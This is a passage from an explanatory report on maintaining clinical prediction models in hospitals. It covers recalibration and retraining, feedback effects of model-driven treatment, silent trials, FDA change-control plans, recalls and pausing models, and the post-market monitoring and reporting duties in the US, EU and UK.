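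Davis and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a supplier's licence may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a model locally. The hospital can then only adjust the settings the product lets it change, restrict or pause the model's use, and press the supplier for a fix.

Restricting a model's use makes sense when it fails only in some settings. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model kept working in its original population after the hospital extended it to many more patients, so limiting it to that population again would have been a reasonable response. The team planned to retrain it on more recent data.

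### A recalibration by hand

Suppose a model's predictions average 10%, but only 6% of patients have the event. The simplest recalibration moves every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where a risk *p* becomes ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A 10% risk becomes −2.20 and a 6% risk becomes −2.75, so the shift is about −0.55.

A patient scored at 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Adding the shift gives −1.40, which converts back to a risk of about 20%. Every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change.

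The shift of −0.55 is an approximation, because it is calculated as if every patient had the average risk. If 900 of 1,000 patients had a predicted risk of 5% and the other 100 had 55%, the average would also be 10%, but a shift of −0.55 would lower it to 6.8%. Reaching 6% would take a shift of about −0.72.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, describe how to find the exact shift. The team fits a logistic regression to recent patients, entering each patient's old log-odds as a fixed quantity and estimating only the intercept. The fitted intercept is the shift that makes the average prediction equal the observed event rate. A second version also fits a slope, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

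A change in the event rate does not by itself mean that a model needs recalibration. When Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model of death after brain injury to a new group, 34% of the patients died, compared with 24% in the original data. The slope needed correcting, but the fitted shift was almost zero, presumably because the model's inputs already reflected the new patients' worse condition.

Recalibration also changes who gets an alert. After a shift of −0.55, only patients with an old score of about 16% or more still reach the 10% alert threshold. If staff chose that threshold because a 10% risk makes a check worthwhile, they should keep it and accept fewer alerts. If they chose it to catch 80% of cases, they need to lower it.

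### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Retraining needs more data than recalibration because it estimates more parameters. Vergouwe and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancers. Only 20% of the men in its original data had such a cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men from a screening programme in Rotterdam, so the original model's predictions were far too low for the Rotterdam men.

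Vergouwe and colleagues first compared the unchanged model with a full revision, which re-estimated all the coefficients. The full revision fitted the new data far better. They then compared it with a model in which only the intercept was changed. The full revision did not fit significantly better (p = 0.40), so the procedure kept the original coefficients and changed the intercept. A team that stopped after the first test would have chosen the full revision, whose predictions were too extreme when checked for overfitting.

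Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) used a related procedure that also works for random forests and neural networks. It tries several updates on repeated random samples of recent patients and measures each update's errors on patients left out of the sample. It selects the simplest update that is not significantly less accurate than the best one. In simulations, it generally selected an intercept correction when event rates changed, and refitting the model when the relation between inputs and outcome changed.

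On hospital data, this procedure mostly recommended occasional recalibration. The resulting predictions were better calibrated than those of a model left unchanged or refitted every year. But when there were few recent patients, it sometimes chose a smaller update than the one later results suggested was best. Davis and colleagues also warn in their 2022 paper that such procedures test for statistical differences but do not check whether the chosen update makes the model good enough to use.

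Other studies mostly favour small updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, one retraining and two recalibrations kept the model better calibrated than yearly retraining did. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that full refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data. Vergouwe and colleagues' testing procedure did not beat recalibration either, so recalibration alone might be a good choice for a small hospital.

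Retraining can still help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts hospital admission from emergency triage. Over six simulated years, the average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months gave 0.892, so retraining more often brought no further benefit. Updating also helped in the Toronto study, although elsewhere some updates widened gaps between patient groups.

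### When a fall in performance is a poor reason to retrain

Retraining can't fix every cause of a fall in a model's performance. If Mayo's team had retrained its model while troponin results were missing, the new version would have learned to predict without them. It might then have made worse predictions once somebody restored the feed. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that technical faults can make a model look degraded when it is still accurate.

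Retraining can also fail when treatment has changed the labels. In the recalibration example, the event rate may have been only 6% because alerts led staff to prevent other events. The patient scored at 30% would still have that risk without treatment, but the updated model would show 20%. If staff treat patients above 25%, they would no longer treat this patient. Ansari and colleagues warn that such an apparent decline in performance could lead a hospital to abandon an effective model.

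Finally, there may be too little new data for a full revision. The Rotterdam data included about 19 men with slow-growing cancer for each of the model's seven inputs, and a full revision still overfitted. A model with 91 inputs would need about 1,770 cases to reach the same ratio. The two San Diego emergency departments would take almost eight months to see that many patients with sepsis, and a small hospital would take years.

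### Learning from the previous model's effects

At least two papers in 2020 described the danger of retraining on data shaped by an earlier model. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated clinicians who always adopted the model's prediction, and found that the false positive rate rose with each update.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when each new score replaces the last. If a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and every point of predicted risk leads doctors to lower the real risk by half a point, the first model predicts 40% and treatment lowers the risk to 20%. A second model trained on those outcomes predicts 20%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30%. Later models predict 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling near 27%, a figure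 that is correct only as long as doctors respond to it.

If doctors respond more sharply to the predictions, the predictions may never settle. For example, if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30% and treatment halves the risk, successive models will alternate between predicting 40% and 20% for a patient whose untreated risk is 40%. The patient goes untreated whenever the model predicts 20%. Liley and colleagues prove that this oscillation can occur even if each model fits its data perfectly.

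Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, studied the problem using records of about 130,000 patients from Boston and New York. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and simulated its use in the next. To represent successful treatment, they changed the recorded outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

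When treatment prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, retraining the model once lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alert threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so the model would wrongly flag 73 of every 100 patients who would survive, instead of 56.

The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be at low risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. The prevented deaths were therefore not the only cause of the loss. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, this change adds about four deaths, while treatment prevents four or five. Such a large loss from so few changed labels is surprising. Performance also fluctuated widely between periods, so the average over all rounds is a safer guide. Average specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on patients and 48%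 when it did.

Never retraining a model doesn't avoid the problem, because using one model can change the data used to build another. Vaid and colleagues also simulated using a kidney-injury model and then building a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths, which changed the new model's training data. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% when staff prevented 5% of the kidney injuries the first model correctly predicted, and to 54% when they prevented 50%. Recording which predictions staff had acted on, or leaving those patients out of the training data, only partly restored performance.

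The final version of the study, published in 2023, advises developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). That seems sensible, provided the hospital logs which predictions changed care. Hiding scores from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients would provide cleaner training data, but it raises the ethical problem discussed earlier. Newer work, such as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), looks for ways to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes.

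### Running a replacement silently

Before switching to a new version, a hospital can run a silent trial of it alongside the live model and compare both models' scores with patients' outcomes. *DEPLOYR* reports that live performance in Stanford's silent trials differed from estimates based on past records, and recommends using the live results for the final decision. A silent trial can also reveal that the team chose its test patients using information unavailable at the time of prediction.

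The comparison is unfair if the live model's alerts already prevent events. Suppose each model flags 100 patients, 60 of them in common, and treatment prompted by an alert prevents half of the events.

| Flagged by | Patients | Events without alerts | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| Live model only | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Replacement only | 40 | 12 | 12 |

Suppose a hospital runs a replacement model silently alongside its live one, and the true positive predictive value is 40% for the live model and 36% for the replacement. Treatment prevents some of the events the live model predicts, but patients whom only the replacement flags go untreated. The records therefore show 20% for the live model and 24% for the replacement, and the hospital would switch to the worse model. A silent run is good at finding technical faults, but choosing between two effective models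 may require randomising which model's alerts staff see.

Scotland faced a similar problem when it replaced a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see the old score and act on it. The developers could not move the trained replacement out of its secure environment because it might have leaked patient data, so they trained it again elsewhere and compared the AUROC and calibration of the two versions. Hospitals should likewise check that the version they install performs like the one they tested.

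### Changes agreed in advance with the FDA

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan for the device, the manufacturer can make the specific changes described in it without a new application. The plan also sets out how the manufacturer will make and test the changes, and their likely benefits and risks.

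For example, a plan for a model that detects bleeding on head scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans stays above 90%. The plan could not allow changes that turn a product for adults into one for children.

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 through Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final, nonbinding guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

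The plans make routine updates easier, but a new version that passes an agreed test might not work at every hospital. If the test labels come from hospitals that already act on the model's predictions, an update could pass and still underestimate risk. Hospitals therefore need to know when the version changes and then repeat their own tests.

### Recalls and withdrawals

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

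A US recall can be a correction such as a software update, so the 60 recalled products did not necessarily all leave the market. The figures also don't measure how many devices had lost accuracy, because a recall can happen only after someone notices a problem.

Hospitals rarely publish accounts of permanently withdrawing a model. The best-known shutdown, the 2020 pause of sepsis alerts at Michigan, was temporary. Vaid and colleagues refer to a sepsis model's "decommissioning" during the pandemic, although according to ACP Internist's summary of the final paper, one hospital temporarily disabled its alerts. The Stanford team recommended replacing one weak language model, but the tool that used it stayed in service.

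Withdrawing a model can harm patients if staff have come to rely on it. Suppose nurses recognised 15 of every 25 sepsis cases in time before they had a model, and 20 with its help. Years later the model has deteriorated and they recognise only 16, but without it they might now recognise only 12, because they have lost the habit of checking. The hospital should compare staff performance with the failing model to their likely performance today without it, and let them practise before removing it. If the model is misleading staff, the hospital may have to remove it at once.

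Withdrawal can also take up staff time, as it would at Mayo, where specialists prepare scans much faster with their artery model.

Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy*, want hospitals to define failure clearly and to plan for removing a system safely and for the supplier going out of business. For systems that change as they learn and cannot be monitored adequately, they suggest "sunset" clauses, under which a licence soon expires unless the system passes validation again.

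A sunset clause prevents a model from staying in use merely because nobody has reviewed it, but it could also remove a useful model because staff lacked time to validate it. A hospital with 20 models on two-year licences would have to validate ten a year. Morley and colleagues propose reserving short licences for systems that are hard to monitor, which seems better than applying them to everything. The review should start well before the licence expires, so that staff have time to prepare if the model fails it.

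### Who can stop a system and restart it

In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, advised hospitals to decide who can take an AI device offline before the device is introduced. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the authority to override the system immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to decide that it is safe to use again.

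These powers should be divided among different people. The clinician treating a patient needs to be able to override the system immediately. Somebody on duty at night and at weekends needs to be able to suspend it for a whole unit. If only a committee could suspend a model that reads 200 head scans a day, the model could process about 500 between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Restarting a system is usually less urgent than pausing it and deserves more caution. The engineer who repaired it can explain the fault, but a clinical leader should also confirm that the checks are complete and that somebody has followed up the affected patients. An unnecessary pause can also do harm, so the hospital should review each pause promptly.

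Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray without knowing how often a brief glance catches a serious error. Human review is therefore a weak reason to keep a suspect model running, unless the hospital has measured how many of the model's errors reviewers catch.

Clinicians also need to know when a model has been changed or put back into use. One surgical risk calculator displays a banner about recent updates, but Davis and colleagues think restarting a paused model may require more explanation than a banner can hold. Otherwise, staff who remember the faulty scores may ignore the corrected ones.

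## Who has to monitor and report

A hospital can pause a model on its own authority, but to find out what went wrong, it often needs information that only the manufacturer has. The manufacturer rarely learns what happened to the patients.

| | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, version history, complaints from all its customers | Patients' outcomes, staff responses, local changes to data feeds |
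| Hospital | Patients, treatments, outcomes, local software changes | The training data, the model's inner workings, results at other hospitals |
| Regulator | Approval documents, reports of harm from many sites | How often each product runs, failures that nobody reported |

Mayo's team could trace its missing troponin results because it ran both the model and the data feed. If an outside company had supplied the model, the hospital would have known about the new laboratory code and the company would have known that the model used troponin, but possibly nobody would have connected the two facts.

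Manufacturers often start with little evidence about outcomes. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials registered under another product name, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

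### The "responsibility vacuum"

In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Kellie Owens, Zachary Griffen and Lasya Damaraju of New York University studied who looks after medical models once they are in use. They interviewed 21 people for 30 minutes to an hour each: ten clinical informaticists (who work on hospitals' information systems), five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists.

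Nearly all of them discussed ways models go wrong, and most could describe a specific failure. But staff had found almost all of these failures by chance or through improvised checks. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

Participants often said that someone other than themselves should do the monitoring. A computer scientist doubted that it was a job for machine-learning researchers, and thought hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. A legal expert compared relying on physicians to catch errors with sending every player off the field except the goalkeeper. An informaticist pointed out that a nurse might see a tool fail for one kind of patient only once every few months, so each failure would seem like a one-off. Staff turnover makes this worse, and another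 informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs.

The researchers explain the vacuum partly by "strategic ignorance", meaning that a hospital may avoid liability for harms it never measured. The interviews support only part of this explanation. Participants described colleagues who knew about the problems but were afraid of being left behind. However, the quotations give little direct evidence that hospitals avoid monitoring to protect themselves in court, and that part of the argument is based mostly on earlier sociology.

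The study found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres. Mayo's twice-weekly checks and Stanford's framework show that such plans exist. All participants did some academic research, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. Hospitals without research staff are unlikely to have better plans.

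### Reporting harm and malfunctions

The law assigns some duties, mostly to manufacturers. The table compares reporting deadlines under the US Medical Device Reporting regulation, the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the rules for Great Britain.

| Event | US manufacturer | US hospital | EU or British manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 working days, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 days |
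| Serious injury | 30 days | 10 working days, to the manufacturer | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unexpected |
| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | 30 days | No duty | 15 days |
| Danger that needs urgent action | 5 working days | No separate duty | 2 days for a serious public health threat |

These duties suit a device that fails visibly, such as a pump that stops. A gradual fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity is much less likely to prompt a report, because each extra missed case looks like an ordinary miss.

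The US regulation counts a failure to meet performance specifications as a malfunction, so a decline in performance might qualify. But the manufacturer must report malfunctions, and the outcome data that would reveal such a decline are at the hospital.

The reporting form is another weakness. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says the form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but nothing specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for a model's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital serves. These fields would make reports easier to compare, but a hospital that has never seen the training data could not describe those differences.

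ECRI now accepts voluntary reports of suspected AI errors, including ones that staff caught before they reached a patient, through a free, confidential network that has handled device problems since 1972. It surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, which is arguably more worrying because their job is to know about errors.

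Voluntary reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they can't show how often it happens. Ten reports about one AI scribe and two about another might mean only that more hospitals use the first.

### Tools outside the device rules

Mandatory device reporting covers only medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

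- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that looks for bleeding on head scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A tool that compares a patient's notes with published referral criteria and quotes the relevant passages might meet all four conditions. The law also excludes administrative software such as billing and scheduling tools. AI scribes that only draft notes generally fall outside the rules too, although respondents to ECRI's survey encountered them more often than any other AI tool. A model that a hospital builds for its own use may never go to the FDA.

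The fourth condition requires only that clinicians be able to check a recommendation. They may instead accept it because the explanation is fluent, and then nobody outside the hospital has a duty to find out how often such recommendations are wrong.

### The FDA's two consultations and the ECRI contract

The FDA has asked for advice on monitoring twice since 2025. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, the agency asked how people measure AI devices in real use, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they balance automated monitoring with human review. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use at scale. The request received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive.

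In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that poses 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The paper suggests setting expectations according to how independently a device acts and how much its output matters clinically. According to the law firm Katten (2026), it also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own product. This would help if the model's supplier changed it without telling the device manufacturer.

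Neither document creates any duty. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also says that it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds.

The most concrete step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker announced it on 18 November 2026. Health Data Management reports that he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable, value or names. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

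*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an advisory group of US hospitals will contribute to an analysis of 12 months of data, which will feed public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, the first full year of results will arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest. Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system. That seems premature, because Schabacker described a framework that hospitals would help to build, and a group of volunteers could cover only some of the more than 1,600 AI devices now on the FDA's list.

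### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law covers gradual decline in performance better than the US rules do. The Medical Device Regulation defines an incident to include any deterioration in a device's performance. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system for each device and report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, even if none of them would need a report on its own. A hospital that makes a device for its own use is exempt from many of the rules, but it has to review its experience with the device and correct problems.

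The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need approval from an independent assessment body. Manufacturers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, which they can do as part of their existing surveillance plan.

Hospitals will also have to monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the manufacturer immediately.

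Manufacturers of AI medical devices will continue to report deaths and injuries under device law. To avoid double reporting, their incident reports under the AI Act will cover only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Manufacturers could therefore have to report a fairness gap to a regulator if it is measured and found to be large enough.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, a year later than planned, and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An unchanged model could therefore remain exempt for years while its patients change, although such a change is one of the most common reasons models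 fail. Device law still applies to the model in the meantime.

Great Britain has had its own post-market surveillance rules since 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, report serious incidents and look for trends in incidents. They must also review the data at least every three years for the lowest-risk class of device and every year for the highest. Three years is a long time for software whose inputs can change overnight, so the plan matters more than the periodic review. Hospital staff can report problems directly to the regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

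### How many hospitals check their models

ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 82% of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias and 79% monitored them after deployment. An earlier study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that only 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

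Part of this apparent improvement may come from differences in what the two studies counted. The earlier figures cover only tests on a hospital's own data. The newer ones may include hospitals that checked only one model out of 20, and ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. Three quarters of hospitals also told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluation, which could reflect either careful collaboration or the vacuum that the New York researchers described.

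The same national survey ran again from April to October 2025, and 2,351 hospitals responded. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that more hospitals had adopted generative AI than the predictive models these checks were designed for. A hospital that can calculate a sepsis model's AUROC may still have no method for checking a note drafted by generative AI.

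The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance for hospitals in September 2025. It recommends ongoing quality monitoring, checks for risk and bias, and confidential reporting of AI safety events. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

### Why small hospitals are worst placed

Routine monitoring can take little time, as Mayo's short checks show. The main expense is building the platform, which for one model costs much the same whether the hospital has 25 beds or 1,000. Somebody also has to understand the results. A computer scientist in the New York study thought hospitals might need to create a new, well-paid job for this.

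Small hospitals also have fewer patients to learn from. Detecting a fall in PPV from 20% to 10% takes about 80 labelled alerts. A hospital with 200 alerts a month has enough within two weeks, but one with ten a month needs eight months, however much it spends.

The earlier study found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those belonging to larger health systems, were more likely to check their models. The American Hospital Association writes that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff to govern and measure them. ASTP also finds that small, rural and independent hospitals lag in adoption. A strict rule that every hospital must monitor its own models could therefore keep useful tools from patients at these hospitals, while having no rule leaves those that do adopt AI without protection.

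### Four ways to divide the work

Hospital and medical groups favour having manufacturers lead the monitoring. The American Hospital Association argues that hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box", and wants standards that would require manufacturers to measure performance and report it to users. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made the same case to the FDA in October. Market concentration supports their argument. About 80% of hospitals that use predictive AI have models from the supplier of their record system, so a few companies could cover most of the country.

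Relying on manufacturers for monitoring is difficult because they don't have data on patients' outcomes and would be judging products they sell. Epic's favourable evaluation of its first sepsis model, for example, relied on billing codes.

The association's own position would also let manufacturers leave some tools unmonitored. In its letter, the association asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools from measurement standards, partly because some are in use for only a few months. Monitoring those tools would then fall to the hospitals that it describes as short of staff.

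Manufacturers oppose new general requirements. AdvaMed, their main US trade group, told the FDA that existing quality rules already provide robust surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after release. The evidence is against this, since the mammography model's recall rate tripled when the images changed, even though the model itself had not.

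**Hospitals could lead.** Only they can see whether a prediction was right, whether a nurse acted on it and whether the patient benefited. One informaticist told the New York researchers that hospital laboratories offer a precedent. In the US, these laboratories must validate tests locally even when the FDA has approved them, submit to inspections and name a director who is responsible for the work. The same arrangement for AI would make an identifiable person responsible where no one is now.

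Monitoring would be much harder for the smallest hospitals, and a hospital that fears liability has a reason not to look too closely for problems. Legal responsibility is still in dispute. A recent American Medical Association brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

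**Hospitals could share registries.** Twenty hospitals with ten alerts each a month would have 200 a month between them, enough to notice a fall in PPV across the group within weeks. The American College of Radiology already runs such a registry for imaging, and the American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes the hospitals in the association's quality registries as a base for similar work.

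Pooling hides a fault that affects only one hospital. If PPV falls from 20% to 10% at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled figure drops only to 19.5%. The registry can compare each hospital with the rest, as the radiologists' registry does, but then it has only ten alerts a month from each hospital to judge by. A registry is therefore good at finding bad updates and general drift, but somebody on site still has to count blank fields to detect a broken data feed.

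**A national body could monitor all hospitals.** Suppose a rare scanner setting causes one serious error a year at each of 100 hospitals. Each hospital would see an isolated case, but a national system would receive about two reports a week. A public body could also publish results that a manufacturer might prefer to keep private. MedTech Dive reports that patients who wrote to the FDA asked for this kind of openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to count the extra visits, delays and distress that an AI error causes, which device reports rarely record.

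However, national systems are slow to build. The FDA funded NESTcc, a centre for gathering real-world evidence on medical devices, in 2016, but the centre didn't choose a partner for its active surveillance programme until 2023. ECRI's project will depend on hospitals volunteering, and those that do are likely to be the ones that already monitor well. Under current plans it covers only devices, which excludes most AI scribes.

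A combination seems better than any one of these, because each party has information that the others need. Hospitals can arrange this without waiting for regulators, through a purchase contract that requires the manufacturer to announce every version change and pass on faults found elsewhere, in return for outcome data without patients' identities. A small hospital could get its statistics from a registry and do only the daily checks of its own data feeds itself. It would still need to name one person to read the results, since most of the failures in the New York interviews lasted until somebody happened to look.
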